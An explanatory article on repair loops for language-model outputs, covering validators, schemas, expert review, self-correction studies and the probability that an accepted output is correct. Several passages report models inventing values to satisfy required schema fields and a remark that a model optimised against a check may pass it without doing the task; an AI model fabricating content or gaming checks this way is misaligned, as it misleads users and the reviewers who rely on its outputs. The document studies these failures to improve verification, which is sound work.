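# Correcting language-model outputs with validators and expert review

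## How a language model, a validator and an expert correct an artefact together

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, one after another. Its developers train it to do this on very large collections of writing, and the request it answers is called a prompt. Most people use these models in conversation, where a reader can understand an answer that is loosely phrased or slightly out of order, but output that feeds another program has to follow that program's rules exactly.

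An artefact here is a language-model output written in a language with fixed rules, such as a data record, a rule for detecting intrusions, a router's configuration file, a planning model, a computer program or a mathematical proof. Many data records use JSON, a text format that stores information as named fields with values. A schema lists the fields a JSON record must have and the type of value each may hold, such as text, a whole number or one option from a fixed list.

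Language models often break such rules. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic for JSON records, with the schema in the prompt. Of 2,896 first attempts, 704 failed the check, though Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 475 of the failures.

Correction usually happens in a loop. A validator, meaning any program that accepts or rejects an artefact, compares the model's output with a specification, a written statement of the artefact's requirements. If the output fails, the model receives the error messages as a new prompt and tries again. Outputs that pass then go to expert review, where a person who knows the field inspects them.

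### The loop, step by step

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, define a repair loop as any workflow that generates, validates and repairs an artefact until it passes or a fixed limit runs out. With the expert added, it looks like this:

```
prompt   = task + source text + schema
artefact = model(prompt)
repairs  = 0

repeat:
    findings = parse(artefact)
    if no findings:
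        findings = check_schema(artefact)
    if no findings and the specification covers meaning:
        findings = check_meaning(artefact)

    if no findings:
        give artefact to expert for approval; stop
    if repairs = limit:
        give artefact and findings to expert for correction; stop

    artefact = model(prompt + artefact + findings)
    repairs  = repairs + 1
```

Each pass through the loop is a round. A parser runs first, turning the text into data that the other checks can use. A schema check then compares fields and types. A check of meaning can follow only where somebody has written down what the artefact should mean, such as tests for a program, a goal for a plan, or a rule that the stated number of items must equal the number listed. Aalto University's course text *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks* gives a simple rule for how strict to be, which is to validate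 the parts of the output that later code depends on. It also separates network failures from content failures. If the request never reached the model, there is no output to repair and the program should send the request again.

When checks run in sequence, an early failure can hide a later one. Models often wrap JSON in a "fence", a line of three backticks that chat programs use to display code, and a strict parser fails on the first backtick. Verma stripped the fence from 681 such outputs and checked them again, and only 48.0% passed. The rest also broke the schema, mostly with text that was too long, but the error message sent back to the model had covered only the parsing failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of retries 24 times, and every time the final attempt exceeded a length limit that the first attempt had already exceeded. Verma proposes removing the fence before writing the error message,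 but did not test whether this would save retries.

A repair prompt asks for a correction and contains the rejected artefact, the validator's findings, or both. The success of the repair depends heavily on how much detail the findings give. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with a text-based game in which a model had to write a short list of commands. The shortest error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The fullest added the location of the failure, the rejected command ("open chest") and up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted. Over 50 games, one model won 14 with the shortest message, 18 when the location and rejected command were added, and 36 with the fullest message. Many validators cannot list acceptable alternatives. A failed test, for example, shows that a program is wrong but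 does not identify a correct one.

Some loops therefore add an explanation step before the repair. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied a version for program code in which a model first expands the error message into a short explanation of what went wrong. The explanation then goes into the repair prompt. An alternative is to discard the rejected output and try again from the original prompt.

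A limit on retries keeps the loop from running forever. It also stops a model from oscillating, where each repair causes a regression by introducing a new fault or bringing back an old one. Developers tend to choose the limit by habit. Kiecker and colleagues tested several existing tools for writing code, writing tests and translating code with three models, allowing up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and after five to seven almost nothing changed. At that point the software needs a fallback designed in advance. In the pseudocode, the fallback is a person who receives the artefact and the list of unresolved errors.

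### What each kind of validator can check

Validators differ in how much of an artefact's meaning they check. Parsers and schema checkers check its form. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, also checks whether the program's parts are compatible, and a type checker does the same without translating. Tests run the program on chosen inputs. A solver searches for values that satisfy or violate a set of logical conditions. A model checker explores every state that a formally described system can reach. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it.

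| Validator | An error it catches | An error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | A missing closing bracket | Text in a field meant for a number |
| Schema checker | Text in a field meant for a number | A well-formed date that is the wrong date |
| Type checker or compiler | A call to a function that does not exist | A calculation that adds where it should subtract |
| Tests | A wrong total on a tested input | A wrong total on an input that no test covers |
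| Solver or model checker | A rare sequence of events that leaves two processes waiting for each other | A difference between the formal description and the real system |
| Proof checker | A step that does not follow | A valid proof of a theorem that nobody meant to state |

Few artefacts can go through all six. A JSON record contains no code to compile, and a specialised program such as VAL checks plans and reports the first action whose preconditions do not hold.

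A false acceptance is a wrong artefact that the validator accepts. Ray and Goyal found one in a small trial on 15 programming tasks, where the loop had access to one test per task and the full test suite was hidden. All 15 programs passed the visible test at the first attempt, so the loop stopped without sending an error message or writing a repair prompt. One of the 15 then failed the hidden suite, and a better repair prompt could not have prevented this. The probability that an accepted artefact is correct depends on the model's error rate as well as on the validator.

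Validators also reject correct outputs. In Verma's study, a model had to give an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, and it returned "888_7th_avenue". This was faithful to the name, but the validator rejected it because the schema required identifiers to start with a letter.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has a one-page procedure for responding to a computer break-in, with five steps: confirm the alert within 30 minutes, disconnect the affected machine, preserve evidence by copying the machine's memory and disk, remove the malicious software, and report to the head of security. The company wants the procedure as JSON so that its ticketing software can display it. The schema requires a title, a contact email address, and a list of steps, each with an action and, if the step has one, a time limit in whole minutes.

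The model's first output gives the time limit as "half an hour". The validator rejects the record and names the field:

```
steps[0].time_limit_minutes: expected integer, found "half an hour"
```

(Programs count list items from zero, so `steps[0]` is the first step.) The repair prompt contains the rejected record and this line. The second output is:

```
{
  "title": "Response to a computer break-in",
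  "contact": "security-desk@company.example",
  "steps": [
    {"action": "Confirm the alert", "time_limit_minutes": 30},
    {"action": "Disconnect the affected machine"},
    {"action": "Remove the malicious software"},
    {"action": "Report to the head of security"}
  ]
}
```

The validator accepts the record, but the step "preserve evidence" is still missing, as it was from the first output, and the contact address is made up because the procedure never gave one. Somebody who follows this record will clean the machine before anyone has copied the disk, and will write to a mailbox that does not exist.

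"Half an hour" was a syntax error, a breach of the language's grammar or of the types and fields that the schema requires. The remaining errors in the second output are semantic, meaning that the record is well formed but does not match what the company intended. The missing step is an omission, something that the source requires but the artefact leaves out. The address is a hallucination, content that neither the source nor the world supports. A semantic error can also be a wrong value, such as a time limit of 300 minutes instead of 30.

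*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning PDF documents into JSON, makes nearly the same distinctions. It compares each output with a record made by human annotators. A field counts as an omission if it has a value in the record but is missing from the output, and as a hallucination if the annotators left it explicitly empty but the output fills it. For one of the five document types, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON under the schema, but only 12.5% of the fields were correct.

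The model made up the email address because the schema required one and the source had none, so no accurate record could have passed validation. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this kind of pressure on thirteen models. One task showed a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 declined to characterise the reaction in 98% of trials, but when a JSON schema required a sentiment field, it filled the field in all 40 trials. In another task, about a support call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and invented one in all 20 trials. It invented a quotation in none of them, because the quotation field accepted free text such as "no quote available", which a field restricted to email addresses would reject.

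One fix is to let the field hold null, JSON's mark for an empty value. GPT-5.5 used an option like this every time Usman offered it, but nine smaller, downloadable models still fabricated in 60 to 100% of trials. The schema's designer also has to remember to include the option. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that forces output to follow a schema during generation, so a required field is never missing. According to the company's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, every field must be required, and a designer makes one optional by allowing null.

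The missing step is harder to catch because nothing in the record shows that it is missing. Requiring at least five entries would have rejected this record. But the company would presumably use the same schema for other procedures, some with only three steps, and there the minimum could lead the model to invent steps. *Padding to k* (2026) measured the effect of such a minimum on eight downloadable models. On documents where a model had listed exactly the right items with no count stated, adding a minimum to the schema led it to pad about a third of its lists. The padded lists satisfied the schema, and about half also passed a check that each entry occurred in the source.

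### Where the expert comes in

An expert can contribute before the loop starts by writing the specification. In the invented case, a specialist in computer break-ins would know that every such procedure needs a step for evidence, and could make that step a separate required field. The schema checker would then catch a missing evidence step as a syntax error, without anyone's help. The specialist could also allow null for the contact address. Ferguson and colleagues built their scoring system so that domain experts can add rules for judging each field to the schema without programming, for instance that "Inc" and "Incorporated" mean the same. Putting expert knowledge in the specification probably takes the least effort, because one rule serves every later artefact, but it covers only the mistakes the expert thought of.

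The expert can also work between rounds, adding a diagnosis to the repair prompt. In a small study by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 repaired its own programs using a written explanation of the errors. When GPT-4 wrote the explanation, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when human programmers wrote it. The programmers did not edit the code, but they explained why the program failed, which the test's error message does not do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current models.

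The last place for the expert is final approval, after the validator has accepted the artefact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this stage in software work. The tests pass and a reviewer examines a compact summary of the changes, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. The reviewer of the invented record has the same problem, because its four sensible steps and plausible address look complete. The reviewer can discover that the original page has five steps only by comparing the record with it step by step.

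The system must not be able to proceed without the expert's approval. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection while leaving the system free to go ahead anyway. The validator's result applies only to the version of the artefact it checked. If the expert adds a missing step by hand, the validator should run again on the corrected record, since people also mistype field names.

### A model criticising its own output

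In the arrangements described so far, a program or a person outside the model decides whether the artefact passes. It takes fewer resources to have the model write an answer, then prompt it to look for mistakes and revise. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from other models, tools and reference works.

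In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called unaided self-correction "intrinsic self-correction" and found that it lowered accuracy. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two. The models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so they changed some right answers to wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The gains disappeared when the correct answers were not used this way.

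*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared GPT-4 with the plan validator VAL as judges of GPT-4's plans for stacking blocks, over up to 15 rounds. With VAL as judge, 88 of 100 final plans were correct, compared with 55 with GPT-4 as judge and 40 for a single attempt with no judge. GPT-4 recognised nearly all the valid plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, and each approval ended the loop. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, but found no sound evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself worked on general tasks.

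Models have since become better at correcting their own work, especially when developers train them for it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained to check its own proofs kept improving them over as many as seven revisions. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a 2025 system in which publicly available models verified and refined their own proofs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

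Ordinary prompting can also help a model correct itself. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. None of the five models tested changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong on these puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning questions. However, a short program could also check such puzzles with certainty. Self-correction has a poorer record where no such program exists. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 28 downloadable models revise their answers to yes-or-no questions about a text, and 20 of them became less accurate.

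## Theory: what follows when an output passes the check

A validator is sound if it accepts no incorrect outputs and complete if it rejects no correct ones. Both properties are relative to a specification. The schema checker in the invented example was sound about field types, but it accepted a break-in procedure with no evidence step because the schema had no rule about evidence. Either property is easy to get alone, since a validator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

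An incomplete validator sends correct outputs through unnecessary rounds of revision, whereas an unsound one accepts wrong outputs, which ends the loop and releases them.

### The argument for a loop around a sound checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a loop can offer guarantees even though the model inside it offers none. Their subject is planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. "LLM-Modulo" is their name for a loop in which a language model proposes plans and a bank of outside checkers accepts or criticises them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

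1. A language model can propose plausible plans, but nothing guarantees that they work.
2. The model cannot reliably judge its own plans, so the judge has to stand outside it.
3. For many planning tasks there is an outside checker, such as VAL, that accepts a plan only if it is correct under a written model of the task. This model lists the possible actions, what each requires and what each changes.
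4. The loop releases a plan only when every such checker has accepted it.
5. Therefore every plan the loop releases is correct under the written model.

The premises about language models are weaker now, because models have become better at planning and at checking their own work. Kambhampati and colleagues supported the first premise with a finding that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The conclusion still holds because it depends only on the sound checker and the rule about release. Even if the language model proposed plans at random, the released ones would be correct under the written model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) extends the argument to OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1, which still made mistakes and had no correctness guarantees of its own.

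The guarantee doesn't cover how often the loop releases a plan, which depends on whether the model ever proposes a correct one. Kambhampati and colleagues call this the completeness of the whole system, as distinct from the completeness of the checker. When VAL's criticisms went back to the model for up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of logistics problems. It solved about 10% of the block-stacking problems when their names were disguised. VAL had accepted every plan returned for the disguised problems too, but the loop returned no plan for most of them.

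### Whether the specification is complete and correct

The argument depends mainly on the written model. Kambhampati and colleagues say only that an accepted plan is "guaranteed correct by its model". They also note that people often specify real planning problems incompletely, and that for something like a space mission each checker can at best give a "no objection" certificate, which clears the plan only on the aspects it checks. They propose that a domain expert build the written model once per domain and an end user complete the problem statement once per problem, both with a language model's help.

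When a model helps write the specification, it can make mistakes there too, and the only remaining check is the person who signs the specification off. In an experiment in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), models inserted checkable conditions into correct programs. The conditions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for holding when the correct program ran, and 0.26 for being strict enough to reject faulty variants. At the extreme, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, a condition that is always true satisfies any verifier but gives no information about the program. A model that sees the program while writing its specification can also copy the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when a specification accepted a wrong program, it had more often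 followed the error than been too weak to reject it.

So a checker can be sound relative to its specification and still accept outputs that nobody wanted. From here on, "correct" means that an output does what the task requires, even if nobody wrote the requirement down. By that standard, nearly every validator sometimes accepts incorrect outputs.

### The probability that an accepted output is correct

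Three probabilities determine how far to trust an accepted output. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the validator accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sound validator has f = 0 and a complete one has t = 1.

An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability pt. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Together these cover every accepted attempt, so the correct share is:

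```
P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 - p)f)
```

Suppose the validator accepts every correct output and 30% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.3. On an easy task with p = 0.6, 600 of 1,000 attempts are correct and pass, along with 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so 600/720, or 83%, of accepted outputs are correct. On a hard task with p = 0.1, 100 correct attempts pass along with 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 100/370, or 27%, of accepted outputs are correct. With the same validator, an accepted output is probably correct on the easy task but probably wrong on the hard one.

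Improving the validator helps, but a hard task needs a much better validator than an easy one. For 95% of accepted outputs to be correct, f must fall to about 8% on the easy task and about 0.6% on the hard one.

Retrying does not change these shares if each retry is a fresh attempt, independent of the ones before. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact version. If s is the chance that a single attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a correct output after at most N attempts is:

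```
P(correct output within N attempts) = (pt / s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)
where s = pt + (1 - p)f
```

The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore make the loop more likely to return something, but do not change the chance that a returned output is correct.

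For a mixture of tasks the result is worse. Take equal numbers of the easy and hard tasks above and vary how many attempts the loop may make on each:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct accepted output | Tasks with a wrong accepted output | Correct share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 19.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 29.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 35.5% | 59% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 41.2% | 57% |
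| No limit | 55.2% | 44.8% | 55% |

Retrying until every task has an output that passes raises the acceptance rate from 55% to 100%. Correct outputs rise from 35% to 55% of tasks, but wrong accepted outputs more than double, from 20% to 45%, so the correct share of accepted outputs falls from 64% to 55%. Most easy tasks pass at the first attempt, so the tasks being retried are increasingly the hard ones, for which an accepted output is least likely to be correct. A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would miss this decline.

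### Resampling against real tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) measured this effect on programming tasks. It found that false acceptances limit the accuracy of resampling, whatever the computing budget. The paper was examining a popular hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests.

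Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of small Python tasks with a few tests each, along with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many of the same tasks with much more thorough tests. They generated at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. The original tests served as the validator and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. If the extended tests also miss some errors, the true number of false acceptances is higher than the measured number.

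Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a strong model's accuracy at a single attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among the programs that passed, the weak model cannot match it with any number of attempts. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o, the strongest in the study. All of these models are now old, and humans wrote the tests, but this limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic and would apply to any model with a validator that sometimes accepts wrong outputs.

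Iyengar's replication, which covered 17 models on HumanEval, is compatible with this, even though the tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o and only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Iyengar reports f, the fraction of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues plot the fraction of passing programs that are correct, and both can rise together. If, for illustration, the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula gives correct fractions of 88% and 97% with those values of f. The strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer of them.

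The value of f therefore depends on both the model and the validator, so a developer who switches to a stronger model has to measure it again. For validators that give a score, Iyengar found that adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the difference. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails a program.

### How many attempts are worth making

A wrong program that reaches users usually does some harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted program a value of 1, each false acceptance a penalty between 0 and 8, and each unsolved task a value of 0. They treated computing as free, which should favour unlimited retries. Even so, with a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because the model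 was more likely to do harm than good. For Code Llama, the share of false acceptances grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.

Their theoretical model shows why a program accepted after several attempts is less likely to be correct. It divides tasks into easy and hard, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The language model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% before any attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. The probability that an accepted program is correct therefore falls from 84% at the first attempt to 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

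The number of rejections is therefore useful to an expert reviewer, and a loop can easily record it. An output that passed on the third fresh attempt needs a closer look than one that passed immediately, even though the validator accepted both.

### Stricter checks and repeated checks

Some validators can be made stricter. If a language model scores answers from 0 to 1, for example, a developer can raise the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.95. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a developer keeps raising the pass mark and resampling until something passes. It uses the ROC curve, which plots t against f for every possible pass mark. A stricter mark lowers both t and f, and raises the expected number of attempts, 1/s.

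The accuracy gained from extra computing depends on the shape of the curve at its strictest end. Accepted answers become nearly always correct if t shrinks much more slowly than f, but accuracy levels off if the two shrink in proportion. The curve's shape at lenient pass marks is almost no help in predicting which will happen. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any record of accuracy up to a given budget, one validator consistent with that record would eventually reach 100% accuracy and another would fall to zero. If the curve is well-behaved, the worst case is that accuracy stops improving. In either case, a pilot in which a few retries helped is no evidence that many retries will. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result depends on the generator's coverage, meaning how much of the space of good answers the model can produce.

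Taking a majority vote among several validators helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. A majority of nine verdicts brought practically no benefit over a single verdict, raising the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points of correct answers when the loop had 64 candidates to choose from. In general, a vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

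Some errors survive because no validator checks for them. Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a flawed derivation passes if it reaches the correct one. According to *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), such cases occurred across all the models and datasets it examined, and drawing more samples did not reduce the problem.

### What changes when errors go back to the model

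The results so far assume that each attempt starts from scratch. In a repair loop, the next attempt depends on the last one and on the validator's findings, which can help or hurt.

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that a repair loop will finish. In its pipeline, a language model works with a formal verifier through four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats), and solving the resulting logical conditions. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model retries the stage until it succeeds. One stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so four take 4/δ. For any δ above zero, the pipeline finishes with probability 1, and the probability of a very long run falls exponentially with its length. With δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and only about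 one run in 800 needs more than 20.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem requires δ to stay constant, earlier failures to have no influence, and the pipeline never to fall back a stage, which excludes regressions. Real tasks also differ in difficulty. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but Iyengar gives the actual figure as 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. For those problems δ is close to zero, so the pipeline may take a very long time to finish. Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials matched the prediction, but these were computer simulations that drew random numbers according to the theorem's own assumptions and involved no language model. The theorem also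 guarantees only that the verifier will eventually accept an output, so all the earlier questions about the specification still apply.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, allow for regressions. In their model a repair turns a wrong output right with probability r and a right output wrong with probability d. If Q is the share of outputs that are correct now, and every output goes through another repair, the next share is:

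```
Q_next = Q(1 - d) + (1 - Q)r
```

The share settles at r/(r + d). A loop improves if it starts below this level and gets worse if it starts above it, however good the validator is. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reaches a result of the same form for models that revise their own answers without a validator, where each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap between accuracy and its ceiling.

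That level ranged from 29% to 95% in the settings that Wu and colleagues measured. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved school mathematics problems, five compulsory repairs raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5% under favourable conditions but cut it from 70.0% to 11.6% in a stress test with a mismatched prompt. The stress test was deliberately harsh, and the repairs went ahead even when the validator had accepted the output. An ordinary loop stops at acceptance, so it can damage a correct output only after the validator has wrongly rejected it. False rejections also do harm under resampling, because the loop discards a correct output and may later accept a wrong one. On the hard task above, a validator that rejected half of the correct outputs would lower the correct share from 27% to 16%.

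For an ordinary loop with a complete validator (t = 1), the earlier formula needs only a small change. Some wrong first drafts pass at once. The rest go to repair, and each repair produces a correct output with probability r. With no limit on rounds:

```
P(correct at the end) = p + (1 - p)(1 - f) × r / (r + (1 - r)f)
```

For the hard task, where p = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the result is 27% if error messages are useless and r is also 0.1, the same as for fresh attempts. If the messages raise r to 0.5, the result is 58%. Feedback can therefore raise the result above the limit for resampling, because it makes the attempts better. Experiments that compare repair with fresh attempts in effect test whether r is larger than p. But even perfect repair, with r = 1, reaches only 73%, because in the other 27% of cases the validator accepts a wrong first draft and so produces no error message. This happened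 to the one faulty program in Ray and Goyal's small trial.

Feedback can also raise f. An error message describes what failed the check, and the easiest way to pass may leave the underlying mistake in place. If r stays at 0.1 but the validator accepts 80% of wrong repairs instead of 30%, only 18% of final outputs are correct, which is worse than ignoring the messages and starting again. In the stress test of Wu and colleagues, repair broke a correct answer in 55% of cases, and the validator's majority vote accepted 24% of those damaging repairs. In general, a model optimised against a check may come to pass it without doing the task correctly.

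### Why omissions escape

The formula treats f as a single number, but f is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose 400 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, 300 because of a syntax error and 100 because of an omission, and the validator catches all the syntax errors and none of the omissions. Then f is 25%, but every wrong draft that reaches the expert contains an omission. As a validator catches more of the errors it can detect, the kinds it can't detect make up a larger share of those that remain.

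Omissions are especially likely to pass the check because most rules apply only to what the output contains. For example, every step must have an action, every time limit must be a whole number, and every quotation must occur in the source. Deleting an item cannot break a rule of this kind. If a list of five steps passes, it still passes with one step removed, and so does an empty list. A validator can look up an invented item, but it has nothing to inspect when an item is missing, so there is no error to include in the repair prompt.

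This happens in formal proof as well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a task to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. The specification required, in effect, that a number appear in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. An empty list always meets this condition, because no number appears in it even once, so the proof checker accepted a program that always returned an empty list. Tests can also accept incorrect programs. Stroebl and colleagues examined a program, written by Code Llama 7B, that was supposed to sort a string of number words but kept only one copy of any repeated word. It passed the original tests.

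A validator can notice an absence only if something tells it what to expect, and there are four usual ways to do this:

- **A required field.** An evidence field would have caught the missing step in the invented example, provided the designer knew that every such procedure has one.
- **A reference artefact.** The validator compares the output with a version known to be complete, as *ExtractBench* does with its human-made records. This suits benchmarks better than daily work, where a complete version would make the model's output unnecessary.
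- **A test.** An input containing the same number word twice would have exposed the sorting program, but somebody has to think of duplicates first.
- **A traced source item.** Somebody numbers the items in the source, and each part of the artefact states which number it came from. A short program can then list the numbers that nothing refers to.

Tracing is the most general of these because it uses the source itself to determine what the record should contain, so it requires no prior knowledge of such documents. In the invented example, it would have shown that nothing in the record came from step three. But it works reliably only if every source item is numbered. If the model that dropped the step also prepares the list of source items, it may drop the step there too, and the record and the list will then agree. A reference to step three also shows only that the model attached the number.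 The text beside it may still leave out half of what the step requires.

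## Controlled experiments: does an error message help more than a fresh attempt?

A loop that repairs failed outputs nearly always beats a single attempt, if only because it gets more tries. Repeated fresh attempts have the same advantage, so a fair experiment gives both methods the same budget and counts how many tasks each one solves.

Repair can improve on a single attempt yet do worse than several fresh attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested a small code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 378 Python tasks. The model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight repairs, for which it was given its failed program and the test output. With up to eight fresh attempts instead, it solved 74.9%.

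An error message helps more than a fresh attempt only if r in the repair formula exceeds the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds on the same task. For tasks that have already failed once, that chance is usually below the average p.

### Counting the cost of repair

Olausson and colleagues set the standard for this comparison in 2023. They arranged the outputs for each task in a "repair tree", with the specification at the root. Several initial programs branch from the specification, one or more explanations of the error branch from each failed program, and one or more repaired programs branch from each explanation. They compared each tree with the same number of independent programs. For example, ten initial programs with one repair each make 20, so the baseline is the chance that at least one of 20 independent programs passes the tests. Generating explanations also takes computation, so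 they repeated the comparison counting tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, and found the same overall trends.

Whether repair beat fresh attempts depended on how the programs were divided between first drafts and repairs. On APPS, a benchmark that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, GPT-4 with ten initial programs and one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Having more first drafts makes it more likely that one is nearly right, while repairing the same bad draft many times adds little. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally from repair on APPS overall, but by up to 34% on the competition problems. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict where repair would do better, because tasks that are easy to repair also tend to be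 easy to solve from scratch.

The next experiment tested whether poor explanations of the errors were limiting repair. When a stronger model explained the errors, the weaker model's repairs beat both its fresh attempts and its unaided repairs at every budget. This held for GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4, and for Code Llama with explanations from either GPT model. Budgets were measured in number of programs, so the comparison did not account for the stronger model's higher price.

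In the comparison with human explanations, 16 programmers examined 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and each program received two explanations. On introductory problems, repairs succeeded 42.6% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 62.2% with the programmers'. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. Seven of the human explanations expressed doubt, but none of GPT-4's did. The researchers did not record how long the programmers took, so it is unknown whether their time was worth more than additional attempts by the model.

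### Separating the parts of a repair prompt

A repair prompt for code usually combines the failed program, the test results and an instruction to fix the program, so an ordinary experiment cannot show which part helps or hurts. İşcan (2026) separated the parts in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, using three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

İşcan selected 290 hard cases, each a pair of a task and a model for which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. For each pair, the model then wrote four new programs with each type of prompt. A pair counted as solved with a given type of prompt if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and other tests that never appeared in a prompt.

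| What the prompt added to the original task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Failed program, with up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Only the instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program, with generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

All the prompts with a failed program also contained the instruction, so İşcan added the instruction-only prompt in a follow-up to check whether the instruction itself was harmful. The follow-up found no clear sign that it was.

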